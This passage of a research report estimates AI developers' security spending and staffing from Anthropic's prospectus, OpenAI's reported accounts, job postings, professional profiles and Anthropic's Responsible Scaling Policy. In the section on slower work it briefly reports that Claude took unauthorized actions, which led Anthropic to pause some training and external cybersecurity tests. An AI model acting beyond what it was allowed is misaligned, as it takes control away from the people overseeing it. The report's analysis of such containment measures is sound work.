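- Cost of revenue is what the company spends on delivering its service to customers. It can include staff who watch the live service for intrusions.
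- Research and development includes the pay of most engineers, and so probably of most security engineers. Anthropic describes some of its long-range security work as "moonshot R&D projects".
- Sales and marketing can include specialists who answer customers' questions about security before they sign a contract.
- General and administrative costs cover management, legal work, finance and offices. Guards and office security usually belong here. So would the sweeps for hidden surveillance devices that Anthropic planned for its offices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

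Companies can record the same kind of security work in different parts of their accounts. A guard at the head office is an administrative cost, while a guard at a rented data centre is included in the landlord's price, which the company records as a computing expense. If the company builds its own data centre, the fence and gatehouse are assets. It spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, so the accounts for any six months include only part of what it paid.

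Anthropic also reports its computing and infrastructure expense, which cuts across the four headings because it groups costs by what the company bought. It covers the capacity used both to train models and to run them for customers. Some of it goes to security, such as activity log storage and the computing that AI agents use to search for flaws. Security's share may be growing as agents take over more of the work. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September.

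### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

Anthropic's October prospectus gave results for the first half of 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 2 November extended them to the end of September. No auditor has checked the nine-month figures (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Press coverage of the two versions gives figures for revenue, computing, donations and total headcount, but none for security staff or security spending, and it mentions no line for security in the accounts. Security is also not named among the uses Anthropic plans for the money it raises. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026) lists these as working capital, operating expenses, capital expenditure, computing infrastructure, and hiring and retention. Security could come under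 any of them.

Anthropic's prospectus discusses security mainly in its risk factors, the section that describes what could go wrong. It lists threats from hackers and insiders, as well as security failures and liabilities that insurance may not cover, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Insurance does not make an attack harder, so a company that includes premiums in its security budget will appear to spend more on protection than it does.

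Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. The length is weak evidence of spending, because companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and a long list could reflect greater danger or more cautious lawyers.

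The lack of a security figure is also only weak evidence that the budget is small. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. A company trying to reassure investors about its profits has little reason to advertise how much it spends on guards and log analysis.

A security budget could also be too small to stand out in a company's accounts. If Anthropic had spent $300 million on security in the first nine months of 2026, that would have been less than 1% of its operating costs. But a company may still mention an amount that small. According to Hindustan Times, the prospectus gives a figure of $200 million for a commitment to work with governments and study how AI affects the economy.

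### An upper bound on Anthropic's security spending

Anthropic's total operating costs are its revenue plus its operating loss. For the first half of 2026, the calculation is:

$16.286 billion + $0.693 billion = $16.979 billion

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the same period. Subtracting them leaves the cost of everything else:

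$16.979 billion − $8.95 billion = $8.03 billion

That $8.03 billion must include security staff's pay, their tools, outside services and most facilities, along with everyone else's pay and all the company's other costs. The same subtraction works for other periods. L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives those for the first nine months of 2026. The third-quarter row is the nine-month figures minus those for the first half.

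| Period | Total operating costs | Computing and infrastructure | Everything else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025, full year | $12.65 billion | $7.33 billion | $5.32 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.98 billion | $8.95 billion | $8.03 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.52 billion | $9.86 billion | $7.67 billion |
| First nine months of 2026 | $34.50 billion | $18.81 billion | $15.69 billion |

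Rijo quotes the amended prospectus as attributing the third-quarter loss partly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. None of that is security spending, so the ceiling for the quarter falls to about $5.7 billion.

A further cut to exclude all pay in shares would also remove some security spending, because security engineers receive shares too. At a company whose value has risen as fast as Anthropic's, shares may be a large part of what those engineers cost. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the nine months, which excludes items such as pay in shares, was $4.081 billion. The ordinary result was a loss of $1.260 billion, so the excluded items came to about $5.3 billion.

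Even the lower ceiling, $8.03 billion, is far above any plausible security budget. If security staff made up the same share of Anthropic's headcount today as in 2024, there would be 424 of them. At $1 million a year each, including stock and benefits, they would have cost $212 million over six months, or 2.6% of that ceiling. Both the number of staff and the cost per person are assumptions, and the first may be much too high.

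The remainder is so large partly because it includes much more than pay. Divided among the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September, it comes to about $1.5 million each for six months. Some of it presumably went on advertising, legal fees, data and payments to business partners. These costs can grow quickly with sales while the security team stays the same size, so a rise in the ceiling between periods is not evidence that security spending rose.

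The ceiling also leaves out the computing bill, which contains some security costs, including whatever Anthropic's cloud providers charge for guarding their buildings and securing their machines. If even 2% of the $8.95 billion bill went to security, that would add $179 million, nearly as much as the hypothetical team of 424 would cost. The only strict limit on all security spending in the first half of 2026 is the company's total operating cost of $16.98 billion, plus any investment in buildings and equipment not yet recorded as a cost.

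So the calculation can rule out only extreme claims. It can't distinguish a developer that spends $50 million a year on security from one that spends $1 billion.

The accounts give better evidence of whether Anthropic could afford to spend more. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile. A security budget of $1 billion a year would be less than 1% of that. If Anthropic spends too little on security, it is not for lack of money. Experienced engineers are harder to get than money, which would explain why the company has borrowed staff from other teams.

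Shareholders could still push companies to spend less on security. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had returned to an operating loss. Managers under pressure to improve the next quarter's result can cut a security budget without outsiders noticing, because the accounts do not show it.

### The training delay as a security cost

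On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, he said the company would extend the delay if its progress by January was not good enough.

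The October prospectus had already disclosed a delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic put off pre-training of a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Because the two accounts may describe the same delay, six weeks is a safer figure than their sum of more than ten weeks.

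A delay costs money because the developer keeps paying for staff and for the computing it booked for the training run. According to thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for $252 billion of cloud computing "regardless of actual usage". The accounts will include the cost of any idle capacity in the computing figure, without identifying it as a cost of the delay. The developer also earns less if the new model reaches customers later, but accounts do not record revenue that a company might have had.

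An outsider can put a ceiling on the idle computing. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, which had 92 days. Six weeks at that rate cost:

$9.86 billion × 42 / 92 = $4.5 billion

This is the cost of everything, including the computers that serve customers, and the delay left most of that work running. If *p* is the share of computing that Anthropic had set aside for the postponed run, and *r* is the part of that share it put to other use, then:

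cost of idle computing = $4.5 billion × *p* × (1 − *r*)

If Anthropic set aside a fifth of the computing and reused none of it, the cost would be $900 million. If it reused three-quarters of that capacity, the cost would be $225 million. Anthropic has published neither share, so these figures are examples, not estimates.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic reused much of the computing capacity freed by the postponed run. CNN Chile reports that the company pools its chips from different suppliers and sends capacity wherever it is most productive. Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic was also short of computing in the third quarter, when it used $5.0 billion of capacity under short-term commitments that cost significantly more than its long contracts. The freed capacity could have replaced some of that, which would have saved money on computing. However, a cluster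 built for one enormous training run may be poorly suited to other jobs.

Lost revenue is harder to estimate. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.7 billion in six weeks. If a new model raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would reduce revenue by about $770 million. But a run that starts six weeks late may not delay the model by six weeks, since the company could shorten later stages or use better methods. Customers might also spend the money on Anthropic's existing models. The larger risk is that they go to a competitor and stay there. Mathur reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

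Even a rough estimate of the total cost would not show how much Anthropic spent on security, because the six-week delay was also for alignment work. Anthropic has not said whether security alone would have required the full delay. Either security or alignment might have required all six weeks by itself, in which case the other added no time. Splitting the cost in half would be arbitrary.

The delay may still be the largest security cost of the year. Six weeks' work by the 100 additional employees whom Anthropic moved in November comes to about 12 person-years, or $12 million at an assumed $1 million per person-year. Idle computing and late revenue could easily cost ten times as much, in which case counting only staff would miss most of the cost.

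In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims more broadly that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he gives no amounts there. The dates of the training run are easier to check than what Anthropic gave up. A delay also brings benefits, including a better reputation with customers and governments, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss these offset.

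### Other costs of working more slowly

Anthropic also had smaller delays in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These pauses were meant to contain the company's own models, so they are partly a security measure and partly a safety measure. Their cost, like that of the postponed training run, is hard to find in the accounts.

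Some security controls permanently slow people down. Anthropic built prototypes of its main workflows under what it calls extreme security practices, including steps towards air-gapped operation, where computers have no connection to outside networks. It then ran real tasks in these environments to find out how much they would reduce productivity. The company gave less attention to matching physical controls, so the test covered only part of what such a system would need.

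The research time lost to a security restriction can cost a company more than the security team that introduced it. If a new restriction makes 1,000 researchers 5% slower, the company loses 50 person-years of research each year, though the security department may have needed only a few people to introduce it. In the accounts, the researchers' pay stays under research and development, and total spending does not change.

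The time that staff lose to security measures also gives a developer a reason to spend more on security staff. A good engineering team can build an access system that takes a researcher seconds to use, while a cheaply built system may make the researcher wait a day for approval. A low security budget can therefore mean either weak protection or protection that slows down everyone else's work.

### OpenAI's reported accounts

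OpenAI has no public prospectus. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, but the L.A. Times reported in September that chief executive Sam Altman had signalled the company would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), a Turkish report relaying CNBC, says observers expect the sale in 2027.

The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified his reporting, according to the newsletter capefearadvisors (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The newsletter's summary of the accounts gives no figure for security spending.

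Subtracting the payments to Microsoft leaves roughly $17 billion. This is a looser upper limit on security spending than Anthropic's comparable figure of $5.32 billion for 2025, because OpenAI also buys computing from other suppliers and the remainder still includes some of those costs. The gap does not show which company spent more on security, since OpenAI's larger remainder could consist entirely of other costs.

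The OpenAI spokesperson's assurance that the company "invests heavily" in security is compatible with any amount up to that $17 billion.

### Money for outside defenders

OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak commitment pays for the defence of other organisations, not its own, and belongs to a different year from the company's 2025 costs. It therefore can't be used to estimate the share of those costs that OpenAI spent on its own security, although dividing one by the other gives about 3%.

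The $1 billion may also overstate what the programme costs OpenAI. If, for illustration, half of it were access to models valued at the normal price, and serving those models cost OpenAI 40% of that price, the company would spend $200 million on the access and $500 million on the rest. The other $300 million would be forgone revenue, much of which OpenAI might never have earned because the organisations could not afford the service. The same problem arises with any commitment that includes a company's own product.

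Spending is internal if it protects the company's own systems and outward if it protects someone else's, whoever receives the money. When OpenAI pays an outside partner to test OpenAI's defences, the spending is internal. When OpenAI's staff give a training course to a hospital, their pay for that work is outward spending.

Some security work protects both the developer and others. If outside defenders use Daybreak to repair a flaw in a widely used software library, OpenAI benefits wherever it runs the same library. Mathur reports that Anthropic is replacing some third-party software with versions it develops itself with Claude's help. That work is internal, but it would also protect others if Anthropic published the code.

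| Spending | Published amount | Whose systems it protects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak commitment | $1 billion | Outside organisations |
| OpenAI's outside partners in its security sprints | None | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's highly restricted computing clusters | None | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's replacements for third-party software | None | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's commitment to study economic effects | $200 million | None; it pays for research and work with governments |

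Companies announce money for security work outside the company to attract partners and goodwill, so they give round numbers. They don't have the same reason to publish what they spend on their own security, so searching company announcements for "security" and a dollar sign will mostly turn up money that does not protect the company.

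## Can job postings and professional profiles reveal the size of a security team?

Job postings and professional profiles can place a security team within a broad range, but neither gives a reliable headcount. Postings show the roles a company wants to fill, and estimating its existing staff from them requires several numbers that outsiders mostly have to guess. Profiles describe actual staff but miss people who don't name their employer publicly, and security staff have more reason than most to omit it.

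### Counting job postings

The method starts with a copy of a developer's careers page on a fixed date. This is easy to get because developers publish their openings through recruitment services that any program can query. For example, Val Town's *HirePing*, a small public program that checks for new AI jobs, takes Anthropic's openings from Greenhouse and OpenAI's from Ashby.

The researcher then sorts the roles into categories and divides the number of security roles by the total to get the security share of openings. Repeating the count on later dates shows whether the share is rising. Companies delete old advertisements, so somebody has to save them as they appear. On its *Leading AI companies* page, the research organisation Epoch AI offers a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, last updated on 25 November 2026.

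Sorting the roles is the hardest step. Anthropic advertises for research scientists on its Frontier Red Team, a group that studies what AI models can do in areas such as hacking. Their job is to help "defend the world against advanced AI-enabled cyber threats", and they work with the company's own security department, among other teams. They belong outside the narrow and middle counts. But the job site hotfix.jobs puts its copy of the advertisement for the group's leader, *Lead, Frontier Red Team*, in the category "Security Engineering". It gives the same label to an Anthropic job building systems that detect intruders, which is core security work. A program that relied on the site's labels would count both as security roles.

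### From openings to staff

An advertisement goes up when a company wants to grow or needs to replace someone, and comes down when the company fills the post. The number of openings on a typical day therefore depends on how many people the company hires and how long each hire takes:

openings = (growth hires per year + replacement hires per year) × average time to fill a post, in years

A company that hires 60 people a year and takes two months over each one will have about ten openings at a time. If *S* is the size of the security team, *g* its yearly growth as a share of its size, *q* the share of the team that leaves each year, and *T* the time to fill a post, then:

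openings = (*g* + *q*) × *S* × *T*

*S* = openings / ((*g* + *q*) × *T*)

Suppose a hypothetical developer has 30 security openings. The other numbers in the table are assumptions about how it hires.

| Growth per year | Share leaving per year | Time to fill | Implied team |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 2 months | 300 |
| 100% | 10% | 2 months | 164 |
| 50% | 10% | 4 months | 150 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.5 months | 800 |
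| 100% | 20% | 4 months | 75 |

These assumptions are all plausible for an AI developer, yet the largest team they imply is more than ten times the size of the smallest. A fast-growing team of 75 and a stable team of 800 could list the same number of security openings.

The table also assumes that each advertisement leads to one hire. If the developer hired three people from each, the first row would give 900. Advertisements that stay up for years are especially hard to interpret. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an anonymous tracker, listed 749 open roles at OpenAI on 21 August 2026, including one for an application security engineer that had been open for 1.9 years. FirstIn suggests that such a role has a very high bar or poor pay, or that candidates keep turning it down. OpenAI could equally be using a standing advertisement to hire one engineer after another. Either way, the advertisement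 adds about as much to a series of daily counts as eleven advertisements that each took two months to fill.

A known company headcount can take some of the guesswork out of estimating a security team's size from job postings. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous analysis of postings from May 2026, put 91 of Anthropic's openings, or 21% of the total, in three categories covering safety, legal work and compliance. That implies about 430 openings overall. The analysis does not give a headcount, but Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, or roughly twelve for every opening in May. If its security team grew, lost people and filled posts at the same rate as the rest of the company, 30 security openings would mean about 370 security staff.

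Security jobs probably take longer to fill than the company average, however. Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent who now runs a risk consultancy, told Reuters that "demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience", according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. If security jobs take twice as long to fill as others, each opening represents about six people and the estimate falls to 185. Security's share of openings would then overstate its share of staff, and a developer with 4% of its openings in security might have only 2% of its staff there.

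### Epoch AI's study of March 2026

The most careful published study of developers' job postings is Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026). It uses roles open in early March 2026 at the leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, to infer the companies' strategies.

Their main finding was that the share of "go-to-market" roles, meaning sales and related work, had risen sharply in a year, particularly for technical staff who help customers adopt AI.

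| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson also counted openings for particular projects. OpenAI had 21 openings to work on its own chips, 15 on a consumer device and seven on robotics. Google DeepMind had nine for robotics, and xAI had 27 for people who prepare training data. OpenAI and Anthropic each had ten openings for sales to governments.

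The analysis of job openings has no category or count for security. Go-to-market and research together make up 43% of Anthropic's openings and 35% of OpenAI's. Security openings are presumably somewhere in the remaining 57% and 65%, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how many there were. The analysis was meant to find signs of new products and markets, so the omission is not evidence that the companies had few security openings.

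The study does show that a security share would be calculated from a small number of listings. OpenAI's 21 chip roles were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total, or between 600 and 840 allowing for rounding. One percentage point is then about seven listings, so two researchers who disagreed about whether 14 roles belonged in security would report shares about two points apart.

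Denain and Hutcheson warn against inferring staff numbers from their data. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. A single advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten, or none. They also note that Google DeepMind's advertisements reveal little about how it sells its models, because Google's existing sales organisation does that work. The same is probably true of security, because Google's central department handles some of it.

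Epoch AI later applied the method to six Chinese developers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) uses a snapshot of the companies' careers sites from 23 June and again reports no security category. DeepSeek had only 47 postings at the time, so a single security posting would have been 2% of its openings. Whether it had one or none that day is very little evidence of the size of its security team.

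### Other counts of openings

Other counts are no better at separating out security. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter article, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to sort openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its "Safety/Security" category combines AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering. The article found that OpenAI's openings in this category were for traditional security, while Anthropic's included machine learning engineers who build safeguards into its products. It grouped IT staff with finance and legal staff in a separate category, so the count may have missed some corporate IT security.

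How jobs are categorized can change even a large category's share of openings. The newsletter counts about 40% of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic as go-to-market roles, while Denain and Hutcheson found 28% and 31%. The two counts may be months apart, but the newsletter also defines the category broadly enough to include marketing, partnerships and engineers who work with customers. Security is a much smaller category, so a similar difference in definition could double or halve its share.

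The anonymous analysis from May covered 3,156 roles at 25 companies and sorted them into 14 categories, none of them security. It shows 58 trust and safety openings at OpenAI and 48 at Anthropic, but those jobs mostly concern how customers use the models. The analysis must have put security engineers in another category, perhaps with the engineers who build computing infrastructure, or left them out.

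The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind on its job board, with the note "AI safety, policy & security roles only". It does not give a separate count for security roles.

No one appears to have published a separate count of security openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For OpenAI and Anthropic, a researcher could make one by searching Epoch AI's archive for security titles and reading each ad. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would take more work, because the researcher would have to decide how many of the parent company's security openings to attribute to the AI laboratory.

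### What individual advertisements show

The text of a job advertisement can reveal more about a security team than the number of openings. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on the hiring of insider-threat specialists, compares two OpenAI advertisements. In early 2024 the company sought an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. By November 2026 it was looking for a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, at $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares and a bonus. The later role involved running cases lasting months and vetting hardware, software and suppliers.

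OpenAI's 2024 advertisement does not show that the company had no insider-risk staff before then. Wording that describes a first hire, such as a request to build an insider-risk programme from nothing, would suggest a gap, but the requirements Huxiu describes include none. Huxiu concludes that ordinary investigators are no longer enough for OpenAI. That is possible, but the company may instead still have its earlier investigators and want somebody to take on the harder cases.

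Anthropic's openings in November included a threat-intelligence engineer, who tracks groups that might attack the company, and an insider-risk investigator. Huxiu reports that the engineer would join an existing team and needs detailed knowledge of at least one state-backed or advanced criminal group. The investigator would handle cases from start to finish and interview employees when necessary. A company with only a handful of security staff would be more likely to hire generalists, so these specialized jobs suggest that Anthropic already had people doing more general security work.

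The absence of a job posting is harder to interpret, because a developer with no opening for an insider-risk investigator may already have all the investigators it wants, use an outside firm, or never have considered the problem.

Some hiring figures exist for one specialism, counterintelligence (the work of finding and stopping spies). Ma (2026) reports them in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, using data from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforces.

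| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 9 | 22 |

It isn't clear whether Revelio counted hires or job postings. Ma writes that Anthropic "has hired 33 employees", but The Straits Times, which carries the Reuters report behind these figures, says Revelio found that developers were posting more roles of this kind. If the figures are hires, and nobody has left, Anthropic has added 56 counterintelligence staff since the start of 2024, or about 1% of its September headcount. That would be a useful minimum for the size of its security team, because counterintelligence is only a small part of security work. If the figures are job postings, Anthropic could have added more or fewer than 56 people.

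Changes in wording may also explain part of the increase. According to The Straits Times, Revelio described the newer roles as "more explicit". A 2024 job investigating leaks might have involved much the same work as a 2026 job whose advertisement lists counterintelligence as a skill, but only the second would be easy to find.

### Searching professional profiles

The profile method counts people who say they already work for a company. The researcher searches a professional network such as LinkedIn for a developer's name together with a list of job titles, such as "security engineer", "detection and response" and "insider risk". The next step is to remove duplicates, people who have left without updating their profiles, contractors who name a client as their employer, and people who sell security products. The researcher then corrects for the staff whom the search could not find:

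team size = valid profiles / (*c* × *t*)

Here *c* is the share of the security team with a profile that names the company, and *t* is the share of those people whose title shows that they work in security.

Suppose a search finds 120 profiles and the researcher removes 24, leaving 96. If 80% of the team have a suitable profile and 75% of those have a recognisable title, the team has 96 / (0.8 × 0.75) = 160 people. Shares of 60% and 50% would give 320 people, and shares of 95% and 90% would give about 112. This range is narrower than the one from postings because the method starts with actual staff and does not depend on growth or turnover.

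An outsider can estimate *c* for a whole company by dividing the number of profiles that name it by its published headcount. If 4,500 people on a network said they worked for Anthropic, which had 5,300 employees in September, the estimate would be about 85%. But some of the 4,500 would be former employees or people making false claims, and security staff may be less visible than their colleagues.

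A better check is to collect the names of security staff who have spoken at conferences or published research for the company, and see how many of them the profile search found. If it found 24 out of 30, or 80%, the 96 valid profiles would suggest a team of 120. This estimate is probably still too low, because people who speak in public are more likely than their colleagues to have a public profile.

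Anthropic could test outside estimates of its security team's size against its own records. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time to study how their output changed as they adopted AI tools, so the company evidently keeps detailed staff data. The study also found that hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgement over field-specific technical expertise. If job postings change in the same way, they will contain fewer of the technical terms outsiders use to identify security jobs.

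### People the searches miss

Vague job titles make security staff especially hard to count at AI developers. Several developers call both researchers and engineers "member of technical staff," so a person who protects model weights may have the same title as one who trains models. A search for security titles will miss that person, and searching for the shared title instead will return much of the company. Job postings are sometimes more specific than the titles people later put on their profiles, so they can show which security jobs a profile search is likely to miss.

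According to the newsletter article on the 708 roles, job postings leave out internal moves, people who join when a company buys their employer, and jobs filled through private contacts. Companies may rely on private contacts more for security jobs than for others, since they might not want to advertise which defences they lack, and specialist recruiters can approach candidates directly. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. People who spent years in intelligence work may be used to keeping their employer off the public record.

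The Indian Express reported that an OpenAI executive moved production engineers to security in August. Neither job postings nor professional profiles would reliably identify them, because OpenAI did not have to advertise for people it already employed, and many of them probably kept their old titles on their profiles.

Developers also encourage staff to be discreet. OpenAI tells employees in training sessions not to wear its logo outside the office, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The advice is for all employees and the report does not mention online profiles, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI tells security staff to hide where they work. But an employee who follows the advice may well be cautious online too, and a security specialist has a good reason to be, because anyone looking for an employee to befriend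 or blackmail could search profiles just as a researcher would.

This caution makes profile counts too low by an unknown amount, and the undercount may have grown since the arrests and spying cases of 2026. If more security staff remove their employer's name from their profiles, a company's count could fall over a year even if it had hired dozens of people.

### The count of 373 safety staff

The best-known staff count for AI developers in 2026 covers safety staff rather than security staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published on 18 March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gave "a rough estimate" of how the companies staff "safety-oriented roles". Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts her total at roughly 373 full-time staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four employed.

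Mentat notes that the counting method and the definition of a safety role are not public. The total could include staff working on alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy. The average also hides large differences between the companies. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* uses a narrower definition, counting full-time equivalents in technical safety research, and lists 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The figure of 200 for OpenAI is about 13 times as high. Some of that gap may come from the different dates, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of safety staff.

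None of this evidence puts a limit on the number of security staff. Multiplying Olson's 3.4% by Anthropic's 5,300 employees gives about 180, which looks plausible for a security team, but the 3.4% is based on a count of people who mostly do jobs other than security.

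## What do safety frameworks commit developers to staff or spend?

Safety frameworks, the published policies that tie a model's capabilities to required safeguards, make many promises about security but give almost no figures for staff or spending. The main exception came in October 2024, when Anthropic wrote that one level of security would require 5 to 10% of employees. Anthropic removed the figure in February 2026, and no other developer appears to have published an equivalent.

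### Outcomes, controls and resources

A developer can promise security in three ways:

- An outcome promise names the attackers the company intends to withstand, such as criminal groups trying to steal model weights.
- A control promise names a measure, such as making a second person approve access to the weights or limiting how much data can leave a network.
- A resource promise gives a number of people or an amount of money.

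Nearly all published promises concern outcomes or controls rather than staff or spending. There is good reason for this, since a company could keep a promise about headcount by hiring people it did not need or changing job titles, and the promise would make it harder to cut staff when AI agents took over some of the work. But a resource promise is the easiest kind to check, because it requires only a payroll list and a definition of who counts as security staff. Checking a control requires access to the company's systems, and checking an outcome requires a serious attempt to break in.

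### Anthropic's 5 to 10%

The sentence on security staffing first appeared in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024. Before Anthropic could claim to meet its ASL-3 security standard, it had to satisfy criteria on threat modelling, security frameworks, audits and models running on other companies' systems. The security frameworks criterion included an item called "Resourcing", which called for "sufficient resources" and said Anthropic expected the standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work".

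Anthropic's policy required sufficient resources and gave the percentage only as a forecast of what would be sufficient, so the company could have met the standard with 3% of its staff.

The 5 to 10% figure is worded more clearly than the 8% share Anthropic had reported five months earlier. It explicitly covers both security and security-adjacent staff, and "dedicated" suggests people who spend most or all of their time on the work. It is also part of the standard for protecting model weights, and Anthropic had a separate standard for preventing misuse, so the people who build misuse filters are probably not included. The figure is therefore close to the middle count, although Anthropic did not define "security-adjacent". Like other headcounts, it leaves out contractors and cloud providers' staff.

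The standard aimed to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. Anthropic listed the attackers it had in mind:

| Within the standard | Outside the standard |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing |
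| Corporate espionage teams | Highly sophisticated insiders working for a state |
| Most employees acting as insiders | |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | |

These are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 should stop, so the 5 to 10% figure doesn't show how many staff a company would need against a state that specifically targeted it.

Anthropic did not explain how it chose the range. Since 8% falls inside it, the company may have described the team it already had. The range gives 50 to 100 people at a company of 1,000, and 265 to 530 at Anthropic's headcount of about 5,300 in September 2026. The larger figures assume that the share stays constant as a company grows. In the earlier invented example, the company's share fell as it grew, and it would drop below 5% once the company passed 1,250 employees, without any loss of protection.

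### What later versions changed

Anthropic kept the sentence unchanged in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (14 May 2025) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but narrowed the standard in a footnote to version 2.2. Until then the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights, those who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

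Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the danger the standard addressed came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. The standard now covered fewer threats, but the expected staff share stayed the same, so the range was evidently a rough guide rather than a calculation from the list of attackers.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, sets no security budget or share of staff for security. Its changelog describes a "comprehensive rewrite" but doesn't mention the removal of the 5 to 10% staff share. Anthropic probably removed the figure because it was part of a list of specific controls. In an appendix, Anthropic calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about its risks.

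Announcing version 3 of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gave no amount. It also warned that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Version 3 therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Security roughly in line with SL4 is among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally.

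Part of the old expectation may still apply indirectly, because Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its summary of those protections lists misuse filters, access controls, testing and "a number of noteworthy security controls", but not staff. Anthropic could halve its security team and still keep this promise if the controls continued to work.

Anthropic's policy still refers to resources twice, without giving a number. Anthropic promises to "resource and complete" ambitious security research projects, and the executive responsible for the policy must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources". Anthropic's page of policy updates lists three later versions up to May 2026, and none of the changes it describes concerns staffing (Anthropic, 2026).

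### The roadmap as evidence of resources

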